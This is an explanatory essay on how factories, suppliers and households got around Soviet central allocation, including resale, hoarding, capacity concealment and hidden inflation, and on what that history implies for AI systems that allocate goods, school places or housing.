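# How people get around central allocation, and what it means for AI planners

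## Why people go around a central allocation

Under central allocation, an authority decides who gets goods, inputs or places, instead of leaving it to prices agreed between buyers and sellers. The authority, or planner, may be a ministry that divides steel among factories, a council that lets flats or a school district that assigns places. People often get around its decisions by reselling or hoarding what they receive, misreporting what they need, or trading favours with whoever controls the stock. All of this counts as evasion, whether or not it breaks a law. Several governments have used central allocation in wartime, but the Soviet Union used it across a whole industrial economy from the 1930s to the end of the 1980s. Much of what economists know about how people respond comes from Soviet archives and emigrants.

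Evasion can help a plan or hurt it. A factory manager who barters privately for a missing part may save the month's output, but a shop assistant who sells meat out of the back door takes it from the people in the queue. An AI planner, meaning an AI system that makes allocation decisions or largely determines them, could also track what happens to the goods afterwards, and might stop both practices. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much the plan depended on the evasion.

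### How a Soviet-type plan allocated

In a command economy, as Ericson's encyclopaedia article *Command Economy* describes it, administrators coordinate production through directives, targets and quotas, and a firm depends mainly on orders from above. In the Soviet Union, the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, set the priorities, and Gosplan, the state planning commission, tried to match supplies to uses. For each important material, its staff drew up a "material balance", a sheet with expected supplies on one side and expected uses on the other. If the uses of steel exceeded the supply, the staff could raise the mills' targets or cut somebody's quota. Either change affected other balances. Making more steel, for example, required more coke, which required more coal. A plan needed tens of thousands of these balances. Ministries then broke the results down into an output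 target for each enterprise and quotas for the inputs it could draw.

Prices played little part in this scheme. Officials set them, usually from average costs, and often left them unchanged for years. In principle, a factory without a quota for steel could not buy any, even if it had money in the bank. The state also tried to keep the bank balances that enterprises used to pay each other separate from the cash used to pay wages.

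Households lived under looser rules. Workers could often change jobs, and they spent their wages in state shops at fixed prices. Ickes (2007), in *Lecture Note on the Command System*, treats the supply of consumer goods as a residual, the output left after planners had settled on investment. Where the official price was too low for the quantity available, the shops ran out while people still wanted to buy. People then had to queue for the goods, or officials rationed them.

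Ickes also stresses that information in this system formally travelled only up and down the hierarchy. A steel plant short of coke had no official way to contact the coke plant. It reported the shortage to its own superiors, and any remedy came down through the coke plant's superiors. Meanwhile, the steel plant's target stayed the same. A directive had the force of law, and the manager was responsible for carrying it out even if the inputs on hand made that impossible.

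The working system was messier than this outline. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, surveyed research in the Stalin-era archives that opened after the Soviet collapse. This research found that allocation usually began with budgets in rubles, whereas *Command Economy* presents planning as largely a matter of physical quantities. An enterprise's binding target was also in rubles, because most factories made too many different products for planners to add up any other way. Planners rarely decided which product went to which customer. Ministries and enterprises bargained over that among themselves, and officials at every level revised or overrode the formal rules. A lot of unofficial dealing therefore concerned things the plan had never specified.

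### Shortage and the resale gap

A small example shows why fixed prices make evasion pay. Suppose that the number of units people want to buy for their own use is 160 minus 20 times the price in rubles, and that the state supplies 100 units. The price that clears the market solves

160 − 20*p* = 100,

so *p* = 3. The official price, however, is 2. At that price people want 160 − 40 = 120 units, and 20 of the units they want do not exist. Economists call this a shortage: buyers demand more at the official price than sellers supply.

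Anyone who gets a unit for 2 rubles can now resell it at a profit. If resale is easy, the street price (the price outside official channels) settles at 3, so the profit is 1 ruble per unit and 100 rubles over the whole supply. While resale is rare, the profit on a single unit can be much higher, because a few buyers in this example would pay nearly 8 and some of them will have left the shop with nothing. The crowd at the counter will also be larger than 120, because that figure counts only people who want the good for themselves, and the price gap attracts others who want it only to resell. *Shortages and the Informal Economy in the Soviet Republics* (Kim and Shida, 2014) describes Soviet households buying in official shops and reselling at higher prices in informal markets.

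Like a reseller, the assistant who controls the stock can profit from the gap, by asking for a bribe of up to 1 ruble a unit. If nobody resells and nobody takes bribes, buyers compete by coming earlier, and the queue grows until the last person served gives up about a ruble's worth of time waiting. More generally, Ickes writes that when planners hold prices below the clearing level, queues and parallel-market prices rise until they clear the market instead. So even a perfectly enforced ban on resale would leave the gap in place and change who gains or loses from it. To close the gap, the planner has to find 20 more units or charge a ruble more.

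János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, traced shortage to what he called the soft budget constraint. Enterprises that overspent could expect the state to cover their losses, so they had little reason to limit their purchases. They even bought up goods meant for households, which economists call siphoning. In the example, if enterprises siphon off 20 of the 100 units, households are left with 80, the clearing price rises to 4, and the shortfall at the official price of 2 doubles to 40. Raising the price to 3 would still leave households 20 units short. In 1992, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed a simpler motive for keeping official prices low: producers held back supplies and pushed those prices down to collect bribes from customers.

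Gregory and Harrison argue against the bribery theory. In the documents they survey, producers press relentlessly for higher official prices, and nothing in them suggests that anyone created the shortages to profit from them. Later work in Gosplan's files also confirmed that siphoning drained goods away from households. This is good evidence about where shortages came from, but weaker evidence about who wanted them to continue, because a shop manager can profit from a shortage that somebody else caused.

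A second sector can grow without a general shortage. Pickersgill (1980) noted that it can also grow out of wrong relative prices, restrictions on private activity and poor policing of state property. If a planner matched total spending to total supply exactly, people might still trade on the side because meat was too cheap and hats were too expensive.

### What counts as the second economy

All this side activity is usually called the "second economy", a term from Gregory Grossman, an economist at Berkeley, who defined it in 1977. By his definition, which *Command Economy* quotes, production or exchange belongs to the second economy if it is "directly for private gain", "in some significant respect in knowing contravention of existing law", or both.

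The shop assistant with the meat passes both tests, private gain and illegality. A manager who illegally swaps spare cement for ball bearings to meet the factory's target, perhaps through a *tolkach* (an unofficial supply agent), passes only the test of illegality. A farmer who sells home-grown potatoes at a licensed town market breaks no law and passes only the test of private gain. Grossman meant to include the farmer. He wrote in the preface to *The Second Economy in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1985), a bibliography, that "second economy" covers legal as well as underground private activity. *Blat*, the use of personal favours to obtain goods, fits the definition awkwardly because it often involved no payment and no clear offence. This is one reason to keep "evasion" as the broader word.

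The legal part was large. Soviet law let rural families farm small private plots and sell the produce. Greenslade (1980), in *Regional Dimensions of the "Second Economy" in the USSR*, reports from official data that in 1975 the private sector had 3 percent of the sown land and a fifth of the livestock, and produced 59 percent of the potatoes, 34 percent of the vegetables and 39 percent of the eggs. Private growers left grain to the big farms and concentrated on foods that need a lot of labour and fetch a good price, and they accounted for about 29 percent of all farm work, so these figures do not mean that a private hectare was twenty times as productive as a collective one. Still, a planner who had treated private selling as leakage and eliminated it would have lost over half the country's potatoes, at least until the state farms could replace them. Greenslade puts the whole legal private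 sector, including housebuilding and services, at a little over 5 percent of national output in 1976 and somewhat under 10 percent of consumption.

Legal and illegal work were also harder to tell apart than the definition implies. The law allowed people to repair shoes or give lessons privately if they bought a licence and paid tax. But the tax rates were so high that, by emigrants' accounts, most people declared nothing, which made their work illegal. Greenslade still counts these services as part of the legal economy, partly because prosecutions seem to have been rare.

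### Three causes of evasion

People go around a central allocator for different reasons, and addressing one may not address another. *Command Economy* mentions three sources of trouble: the centre and the people below it have different information, they have different interests, and the indicators the centre rewards may be poor measures of what it values.

All three can occur in the market with 100 units. A planner who lacks information might wrongly believe that demand is 140 minus 20 times the price, set a price of 2, and expect the market to clear. A second planner knows the true demand but still sets the price at 2 so that poorer households can afford the good. This planner's aims differ from those of the people who would gladly pay or charge 3. A third planner uses the number of units shipped as a stand-in for useful goods and rewards the factory for each one, so the factory ships 100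 units, a third of which fall apart.

Lack of information was partly a problem of capacity. Gregory and Harrison mention that the huge metals administration of the ministry of heavy industry had three people in the department that set official prices for metal products. Software could have kept those prices current, which three people could not, and redone the material balances each time a mill broke down. Soviet directives often arrived late and lacked detail. But some information was missing because people withheld it. Arms suppliers refused to tell the defence ministry their costs, claiming the figures were too sensitive to share with it, and then held out for higher prices. More computing power does not make people disclose figures they gain by hiding. Friedrich Hayek's argument that much economic knowledge is scattered among people and never reaches any centre also belongs under this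 cause.

People also go around a central allocator because their aims differ from its own. Gregory and Harrison conclude from Stalin's decisions, and from the data he followed most closely, that he was trying to maximise the economy's surplus, meaning output minus consumption. He kept consumption low while watching for the point at which workers might revolt. Households wanted to consume more. Better data would have let Stalin push consumption closer to that point, giving people more reason to go around the plan. Aims also differed inside the government. Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's deputies, defended the general interest while he oversaw transport for the party, but began demanding more rails and more investment as soon as he became transport minister. A planner with kinder goals than Stalin's would still face this problem whenever it gave one person something scarce that another wanted.

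Stand-in measures can reward bad work. Gregory and Harrison describe an archival case in which the managers of an aircraft factory were reprimanded in 1934 for poor-quality work, then rewarded days later for fulfilling the plan. The plan was in rubles, and they had produced enough rubles' worth of aircraft. Evading a rule by satisfying its own measure is usually called gaming. But a measure can mislead even when managers act in good faith. *Command Economy* points out that even the best-motivated managers, following every official rule, would sometimes make different decisions than their superiors would have made on the spot. A total in tons or rubles doesn't specify assortment, quality or timing, so somebody has to decide those.

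Better computing helps mainly with the lack of information, and mainly where nobody is hiding the information. It helps somewhat with stand-ins, since a planner that can follow two hundred measures has less need to rely on one, but people will still learn which of the two hundred are rewarded. It has no direct effect on differing aims, because a planner that can instantly calculate the clearing price of 3 may still have reasons to charge 2.

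### Three kinds of AI planner

How well the Soviet evidence applies to an AI system depends on what the system allocates. It may run a single programme that allocates school places, social housing or hospital appointments. It may divide a firm's stock among warehouses or a platform's jobs among drivers. Or it may plan a whole economy, as Gosplan tried to. Only the first two kinds exist today in any form, and many of them are only partial cases of central allocation. Officials can often override the software that ranks housing applicants, and a ride-hailing platform that assigns trips also changes its prices.

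Today's central allocators operate within a market economy, which Gosplan did not. Ickes draws the same contrast with the many large firms that Britain owned before the Thatcher government. Those firms faced market prices and foreign competitors, so their managers could find out what their resources were worth elsewhere. A retailer's stock-allocation software can use outside prices in the same way, and a driver who dislikes a platform's assignments can leave for another. Much less of this applies to a programme that allocates something with no legal market. A family that misses a place at the only good state school nearby may have no alternative, much like a Soviet household facing an empty shop counter. It then has some of the same reasons to get around the allocator, for example by misstating its address.

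## What the case for AI planning assumes about people

Once people learn how a planner uses a piece of information, some of them change what they report or what they do. For example, a family may misstate its address to win a school place because the allocator uses addresses. Most arguments for AI planning are instead about true facts that a planner cannot collect or process in time. They treat people as sources of data whose wants, costs and skills stay the same whether or not anyone plans for them.

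A proposal's explanation of why earlier planning failed can reveal what it assumes about people. In *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs the economy, Parson (2020) attributes the failures mainly to human planners' inability to manage the data gathering, analysis, computation and control required. If that is right, better machines will fix most of what went wrong. They will fix much less if factories and households had their own reasons to go around the plan.

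### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the socialist calculation debate, over whether planning can work at all, in 1920. In *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) stress that Mises was willing to assume benevolent planners who already had a list of the final goods society wanted. They would still have to decide how to make those goods, and most inputs have many possible uses. Where nobody privately owns and trades steel, land or machines, these things have no market prices, so planners have no common unit for comparing the costs of different methods. Some socialists had suggested labour hours as the unit, but Mises objected that these leave out other scarce inputs, such as natural resources.

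In the 1930s Oskar Lange, Abba Lerner and other socialist economists replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's version, the board would announce a price for each input, raise it if the input ran short, lower it if stocks piled up, and so find the right prices by trial and error. Lange later thought the trial and error unnecessary. P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* reprints a 1967 passage in which he proposed putting the equations on a computer, which he said would solve them in less than a second.

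Friedrich Hayek answered in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" that nobody has the numbers to put into the equations. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half empty. Some of it is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't put it into words. Prices let people act on such knowledge without passing it on. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu repeats Hayek's best-known example, in which tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and people who use tin use less of it without having to know why.

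Evasion hardly comes into this. Mises put the planners' motives aside, and the knowledge of Hayek's shipper stays local mainly because it is hard to pass on in time. Hayek also describes a trader who makes a living from price differences between places. That trader would have a reason to keep quiet even if the knowledge were easy to pass on, but Hayek's argument doesn't depend on that reason. So a machine that could collect and process everything people know would solve much of the problem in Hayek's 1945 essay, but it would still be unclear whether people would let it collect what they know.

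### Headquarters and its managers

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the most exact argument that AI weakens Hayek's case. It models a headquarters and two local managers, for example a café franchise and the people who run two of its cafés. Each party first decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Then they produce and divide the proceeds. The model compares central ownership, in which headquarters owns both cafés, with local ownership, in which each manager owns one.

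The parties divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value. If the parties joined the group one at a time, each would add something to what those already there could achieve. A party's share is the average of what it adds across the six possible orders of joining. A manager's share therefore depends partly on what the manager could achieve alone, or with headquarters but without the other manager. Effort that improves those fallbacks raises the manager's share even if nobody ever uses them.

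The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, *λ* (lambda), is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort is when headquarters can direct both cafés together instead of just one. If *λ* is 1, coordination adds nothing. Local autonomy, *α* (alpha), is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of that effort's value with one café that the manager could get without headquarters.

Write *v* for what a little more effort yields when a manager works with headquarters and one café. Part of the manager's reward comes from all three parties working together, and is the same under either form of ownership. The rest is

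central ownership: *λv*/6

local ownership: *v*/6 + *αv*/2.

The sixth comes from the single order in which the manager arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. The half comes from the three orders in which the manager arrives before headquarters, and so has only the café to work with. Under central ownership the manager lacks even that, and the term vanishes. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when *λ*/6 is greater than 1/6 + *α*/2, which is the same as

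*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. Coordination has to make managers' effort 1.6 times as productive if they could get a fifth of the value alone (*α* = 0.2), and 2.5 times as productive if they could get half (*α* = 0.5). Central ownership can still produce more below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

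Hayek's argument enters the model as a restriction on who can hold knowledge. Suppose that only the local manager knows the neighbourhood and that a café is useless without this knowledge. When headquarters works with one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café, because the person who knows how to run it is missing. This removes the coordination gain, *λ*, so the central reward shrinks to *v*/6 and local ownership is better whenever *α* is above zero. If AI can turn the knowledge into data, headquarters can own the data along with the café, which restores *λ*. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, whose analysts may now learn from till records what a shopkeeper once knew about a customer's taste in ice cream.

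AI also lets headquarters handle more cafés at once. With *N* managers, and a headquarters that can process only *K* of their cafés, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, a headquarters that can process 50 of the cafés needs a coordination gain of about 2.4, and one that can process all 100 needs about 1.2.

Some evidence supports the model. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, bake and give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Both companies took decisions away from people in the stores, and Walmart became enormous. Both also sold at market prices to customers who could shop elsewhere, which limited how long a bad central decision could go unnoticed.

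The managers in the model work less when ownership leaves them with less to fall back on, a response that many proposals for AI planning leave out. But nobody in the model lies or conceals anything. The parties choose the form of ownership cooperatively, and once AI can codify what a manager knows, headquarters can have that knowledge. A real manager might notice that handing it over also means giving up the fallback, and keep some of the knowledge out of the database, much as Soviet arms suppliers kept their costs from the defence ministry. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could hold centralisation back, including rare situations that machines handle badly, communication delays, and laws that require human decisions, but they don't include deliberate concealment.

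### If the managers can deal with each other

The model also rules out any coalition between the two managers that excludes headquarters. All cooperation must go through headquarters, just as all information in the Soviet hierarchy formally went through the center. Yet a large part of the second economy consisted of deals made directly between managers, such as trading one's spare cement for another's ball bearings.

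Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't work out what would happen if managers could deal, but their arithmetic extends to it. Suppose that two managers who own their cafés can pool them, and that pooling makes each one's effort *μ* (mu) times as productive as it would be alone. In one of the six orders, a manager arrives after the other manager but before headquarters. That case used to count as working alone and yield *αv*. Now it yields *μαv*, so the reward under local ownership becomes *v*/6 + *αv*/3 + *μαv*/6, and the condition becomes

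*λ* > 1 + (2 + *μ*)*α*.

If pooling adds nothing to the value of effort (*μ* = 1), the condition is the same as the original. If pooling doubles that value (*μ* = 2), the required coordination gain rises from 1.6 to 1.8 when *α* is 0.2, and from 2.5 to 3 when *α* is 0.5. Headquarters has to offer more because the managers can now arrange some of the coordination themselves.

That calculation still assumes that an owner can keep everyone else from using its property. Under central ownership two managers would have nothing to pool, so their freedom to deal would be worthless. Soviet managers owned nothing either, and they traded the state's cement anyway. So suppose that managers under central ownership can covertly get a fraction *δ* (delta) of what they could have got as owners, whether alone or together. Leaving everything else unchanged, the condition is now

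*λ* > 1 + (1 − *δ*)(2 + *μ*)*α*.

With *α* at 0.5, *μ* at 2 and *δ* at 0.5, the required gain falls from 3 to 2, which is lower than in the original model without deals. Central ownership does better when managers can make side deals, because that option restores some of the reward for effort that central ownership took from them. They don't have to carry out the deals, since being able to is enough to improve their bargaining position.

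This calculation does not justify pilfering, because it counts effort but ignores the cement that headquarters loses, and a large enough loss would outweigh any gain in effort. It also treats all effort as useful, though a manager may put effort into hiding cement. The calculation does show that AI could have two opposing effects. An AI that codifies local knowledge makes central ownership more attractive, but if it also detects every side deal, it reduces *δ* to zero and raises the required gain back to 3. A company or ministry that installed both functions together would need some other way to reward its managers.

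### The exchange of 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu brought the calculation debate to a wider public by suggesting that AI could, for the first time, make the planned economy people dreamed of in the twentieth century realistic (extract in INDEP, *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate*, 2026). The economist Craig Pirrong attacked the column in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. He quotes its central claim that AI might do without price information by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost".

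That sentence treats people as sources of data, which is more defensible than Pirrong allows. A planner that predicts from behaviour doesn't have to ask people anything, so they can't lie on a form. This protects the planner only until people learn which behaviour it measures. For example, if this month's electricity use determines next month's ration, a household has a reason to leave the heating on.

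Pirrong makes three objections, which differ in what they assume about people. One is that most of the relevant information can't be collected. How much a person values leisure over goods is internal and may change from day to day, and a machine may break, or a worker may find a better way to use it. In this objection, people are still sources of data, though poor ones. Another objection is that information inside organisations is private. Employees know a great deal that their employers don't, and firms design accounts and pay schemes to draw it out of them. Pirrong asks why AI would find this easy if firms struggle with it. This objection, unlike the first, assumes that people have reasons to withhold what they know.

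The remaining objection is that an AI that learns from market transactions would lose its source of data once it made the allocation decisions, because the transactions would stop. This is a serious objection to a plan for a whole economy but a weak one to a retailer's stock software, which can keep using outside prices. Even a whole-economy planner might still have transactions to learn from, since people in the Soviet Union kept trading at street prices, but it would have to find those trades and decide what to do about them.

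Other critics focus on knowledge that is hard to record or doesn't exist yet. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), by the Dutch pension investor APG, points out that consumers weren't asking for an iPhone in 2006, and that Apple found out how many people would buy one only by making it. Even the AI company Thinking Machines has taken Hayek's side. DBx (2026) quotes its statement that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and that more intelligence would not have saved central planning. These may be good reasons to expect an AI planner to miss things, but they don't help much in predicting what people will do to get around it.

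*An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work and whose uncle is the local mechanic. A planner would need to know both facts to allocate efficiently, but the paper considers it unlikely to know about the uncle. If garages had a waiting list, Sarah could also get around it through him. The information that would help a planner find her a cheap repair would therefore also reveal a likely case of *blat*.

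Some writers do describe people who react. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, argues that comprehensive AI planning raises problems of truthful revelation (getting people to report honestly), gaming and surveillance. A 2025 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Human Progress as *AI Can’t Replace Free Markets*, warns that consumers may hoard or barter and businesses may invest less, making the planner's data unreliable. This is the right worry, but the article gives it only a few lines, as one more reason to reject AI planning. Someone running a housing list needs to know which data will become unreliable first, and by how much.

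Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* goes further, arguing that there is no fixed economy for a planner to measure, because people's expectations shift when the planner observes them and intervenes. Taken literally, the argument is too strong. Tax authorities and supermarkets also observe people and intervene, and their forecasts remain useful even though people respond. How quickly people adapt, and how much they gain by adapting, will vary between programmes.

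Acemoglu argued in a 2023 column that even an AI that could do all the computing and data collection that markets do would give great power to whoever controlled it. His example is the famine of the early 1930s that killed five million Ukrainians. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Peasants who hid grain were trying to survive, and better data would have helped the state find it. Whether an AI planner should stop evasion therefore depends in part on what the planner is trying to do.

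Readers may also come across Jayadev and Mason's *Green Energy, AI, and Planning* as part of the same exchange, but they wrote it in May, so it isn't a reply to Sandbu. They argue that market economies already plan, through finance. A few technology executives and investors directed the boom in data centres, and Chinese officials directed the one in solar panels, in both cases ahead of any profit. This is a good reason not to compare AI planning with a market in which nobody plans. But they don't discuss how people respond to a plan, which differs between finance and central allocation. An inventor whom one investor turns down can legally approach another, while a Soviet factory without a steel quota had to go to a *tolkach*.

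### The best case for digital planning

The better proposals for AI planning require the centre to know less than the kind of planner critics mostly attack, which collects everything and issues orders. Dapprich and Greenwood describe planners who start from a list of technically possible production methods and use a computer to find the best combination. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who favours planning, projected from small test economies that a supercomputer could plan five years of output for 200 million products in 22 minutes. At that speed, a planner could redo the plan every day.

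The calculation also produces "shadow prices". The shadow price of copper is how much the best achievable result would improve if the planner had one more unit. An engineer who sees a high shadow price can look for a design that uses less copper, drawing on knowledge that never reaches the centre. If this works, it gives a planned economy something close to what Hayek valued in the price of tin. The version that Dapprich and Greenwood describe still plans by sector, so it doesn't produce instructions for individual firms.

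Households would receive tokens to spend on consumer goods in shops, and two feedback loops would connect their choices to the plan. In the example from section 1, the shops had 100 units at a price of 2, and the market would have cleared at 3. The first loop raises the price to 3 tokens. The second compares this price with the cost of production. If a unit takes 2 tokens' worth of resources to make, consumers value it above its cost, so the planner raises the output target. Output can grow to 120 units, and the price then falls back to 2.

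This design prevents much ordinary evasion. Once the price clears the market, resellers can't profit from a gap between the set price and what buyers would pay, and shop assistants have little to gain from selling goods secretly. A planner who wants poor households to afford the good can give them more tokens and leave the price alone. The tokens also don't circulate, so a reseller would have to take payment in something else. Critics who predict Soviet queues under this system haven't read the proposal carefully. However, the design doesn't help a school district that refuses on principle to sell its places.

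Production is the harder problem, because the computer can choose only among the methods that factories report, and a factory that conceals its best method has an easier time. Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge that their approach leaves the question of incentives open, and they expect the debate to turn increasingly to it. They suggest rewarding good management and innovation with additional consumption goods, and mention social norms as a possible supplement. Extra goods would give managers a reason to innovate, but also a reason to appear innovative when they aren't, so the planner has to be able to tell the difference.

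Robin Hahnel, an economist who advocates participatory planning, has a more definite answer. Workers' councils would propose their own plans, and a council whose output brought more social benefit for each unit of social cost would get its proposals accepted more easily. Its members could use the improvement to work less hard or in better conditions. Samothrakis (2024), who supports computerised planning, quotes this argument in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* but isn't convinced, and calls such answers to the problem of innovation "often afterthoughts". A council could also improve its ratio of benefit to cost by overstating the benefits, so the ratio would need protecting.

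Samothrakis takes cheating more seriously than most advocates do. If a planner orders 100 loaves, he writes, the bakery has every reason to cut corners, and more detailed instructions lead to more sophisticated cheating and a heavier bureaucracy. He wants planners to concentrate on basic goods with many uses, such as tools and processed materials, and to leave the market running alongside so that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere.

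Pirrong gives the best working example of central allocation by computer. In much of the United States, a grid operator collects offers from power stations and bids from buyers, and software decides how much each station generates, at intervals as short as five minutes. Pirrong compares this to the planning that Lange and Lerner had in mind. A station that asks too much can lose the sale to a cheaper one, so the operator doesn't have to guess its costs or trust it to be public-spirited. Competition restrains a station less when the grid can't do without it and its owner knows that.

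## Anticipating how managers and suppliers will bend the plan

Many Soviet factories had leverage because their customers had few other suppliers and planners depended on the factories themselves for most of what they knew about capacity and costs. How managers used this leverage is fairly predictable from what the planners rewarded. For decades the best account was *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), for which the American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers. They described false reports, hoarded labour and materials, and unofficial supply agents. The archives have since confirmed much of this and provided the prices.

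### Concealing capacity

Soviet planners often set a factory's target by adding a little to its output from the year before, which Russians called planning "from the achieved level". This gave managers a reason to avoid very good years, because each one raised the next target. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year. Its first target is 100, and planners set each later target 3 percent above the previous year's output. Everyone at the factory gets a bonus each year it meets its target. If it makes 120 units in the first year, the next target is about 124, which it can't reach, and the bonuses stop. If it makes exactly what the plan asks for, the target doesn't pass 120 until the eighth year, so the factory collects seven bonuses. The planners lose 20 units in the first year, 17 in the second, and so on.

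Planners could not have found the factory's true limit by raising its target until it failed. Harrison (1998) points out in *Prices, Planners, and Producers* that when output fell short, planners could seldom tell whether the factory lacked capacity, the workers had not worked hard, something had broken, or the plan was wrong. A manager could also miss a target on purpose, giving up one year's bonus so that planners would expect less afterwards.

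Managers who were caught often received light penalties. In *Economic Crime and Punishment*, Belova examined the files of the commission that disciplined Communist Party members from 1934 to 1939. Among managers who falsified reports, the most common offence was understating capacity. The director of the Karl Liebknecht factory had understated his by more than half. He received the mildest penalty available, partly because his factory had produced 50 percent more than its plan, which was low because of his false report.

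### Asking for too much

Managers hoarded inputs because deliveries were unreliable and because budget constraints were soft, so overspending rarely closed a factory. Gregory and Harrison trace soft budgets to the 1920s, when the Bolsheviks gave up on making industry finance itself and used price controls and subsidies to mobilise it. Later attempts to harden budgets failed because the state could not commit to refusing more money. Once it had paid for half of a project, finishing often looked better than writing off the money, and managers knew this when they started. For example, funders went on paying for steam-powered bombers long after the idea had failed.

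At the end of 1932 the minister of heavy industry, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, tried giving managers more freedom by cancelling the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries. He told producers and users to arrange supplies between themselves. The users tried to place vastly inflated orders, and the producers accepted only a small fraction of them.

Planners expected padded requests and cut them accordingly. One supply official told the minister that factories had fulfilled 102 percent of their production plans with only 40 percent of the supplies they had requested. Suspecting that they had used leftover stock, the official checked the previous year and found that they had fulfilled 103 percent of their plans, again with 40 percent of the supplies. Such cuts penalize managers who request only what they need. If planners grant 40 percent of every request, a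 factory that needs 40 units and asks for 40 gets 16.

The requests also became less informative over time. In the regular allocation of cars and trucks, planners filled 15 percent of orders in 1932 and almost 90 percent by early 1937. Production had grown, but Gregory and Harrison think customers had also learned to ask for roughly what they expected to get, which was the previous year's amount. An allocator would have been wrong to conclude from the 90 percent that customers were nearly satisfied.

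Some petitioners bypassed the regular process and wrote directly to the government to ask for vehicles. In *Commissars and cars*, Lazarev and Gregory (2003) studied 557 of these requests from 1933. A commission of three Politburo members decided them, and the study tested whether it sent vehicles to where they would add most to output or to people whose loyalty it wanted. The political explanation fitted the decisions well, and the economic one failed. Party bodies asked for 3 percent of the vehicles requested and received 12.5 percent of those granted, while timber and small-scale industry asked for 10.4 percent and received 2.7 percent.

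Many petitioners sent detailed calculations of their production needs. An adviser usually underlined the petitioner's name, the number of vehicles and sometimes the intended use, and much of the rest never reached the commission. The petitions didn't include how many vehicles the petitioner already had, which was hard to find out and easy to misstate. The study covers one good in one year, and it leaves out the larger quarterly allocations, where political and economic motives are harder to separate. Still, a petitioner in 1933 would have done better to find a patron than to improve the calculations. Software that read every petition in full would change this only if the people who set its goals wanted the vehicles to go where they were most useful.

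### Tolkachi and side deals

When official supplies failed to arrive, a manager could send a *tolkach* to get them. Belova found that a supply agency in Rostov offered these agents a salary of 400 rubles, plus 6 rubles for each planned carload of metal once deliveries had passed 80 percent of the plan, and 12 rubles for each extra carload of low-quality metal. The agency already had a right to the planned metal, so paying a bonus for the last fifth suggests that it didn't expect all the metal to arrive without help.

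Hiring a *tolkach* led to other offences. Belova describes an imaginary honest manager who wants only to meet the target, but who ends up breaking the law at least half a dozen times without keeping any of the money. The official staffing plan has no post for a supply agent, so the manager falsifies the budget to pay one. The supplier then asks for more than the official price, and the manager raises the money by overcharging the factory's own customers. If that isn't enough, the manager sells goods allocated to someone else. Workers need extra pay and local officials expect presents, so the manager submits false invoices to the state bank to get cash.

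Real managers did all of these things. The Dzerzhinsky glassworks sold window glass for 200 to 250 rubles when the official price was 48, and traded some of it for fish and dairy products for the workers' canteen. Coal mines in the Donbass swapped twenty carloads of coal for eight of roofing felt. Barter was safest because it left no trace in the accounts and inspectors rarely had time to count warehouse stock.

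### Meeting a ruble target with fewer goods

Because most binding targets were in rubles, a factory could also meet its plan by raising prices. A plan for 100 units at 10 rubles each is a target of 1,000 rubles. If the factory raises its average price to 12.50 rubles without the planner noticing, 80 units are enough. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) calls this hidden inflation. It was hidden only from the planner, since customers knew what they were paying.

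Planners could usually catch a factory that charged more for an existing product, so it was safer for the factory to change what it made. It could make more of the products whose official price was high for the work they took. Harrison describes branches where planners credited several grades of a product at one average price, so making the low grades was the easiest way for a factory to raise its output in rubles.

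New products gave managers more scope to bend the plan. A factory based the planning price of a new machine on its costs at the start of production, when volumes were low and overheads high. If a machine cost 100 rubles to make at first and 60 with experience, the factory still counted 100 rubles towards its target for each one. Berliner described managers who relaunched old products with trivial changes to get a new price, and called this "simulated innovation". Harrison found no direct evidence of it before 1950, so it may have been a habit of the later Soviet economy.

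Some managers made products look worse than they were. A decree of March 1933 let factories use defective materials in special workshops and sell the results freely, outside the plan. In the wool industry, reported quality fell to about a third of its earlier level within four months. The Stalingrad tractor works assembled and sold tractors from parts it had marked as defective. Party inspectors warned the manager but wanted the work to continue, because it produced an extra 600 tractors a year.

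Opportunities to hide price rises varied by industry. Harrison and Kim estimate hidden inflation for 1951 to 1987 by comparing official growth rates with those of the CIA, whose analysts had tried to remove the hidden price rises.

| Branch | Official growth, % a year | CIA estimate, % a year | Hidden inflation, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Chemicals | 10.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
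| Wood, pulp and paper | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Construction materials | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Light industry | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Ferrous metals | 6.3 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
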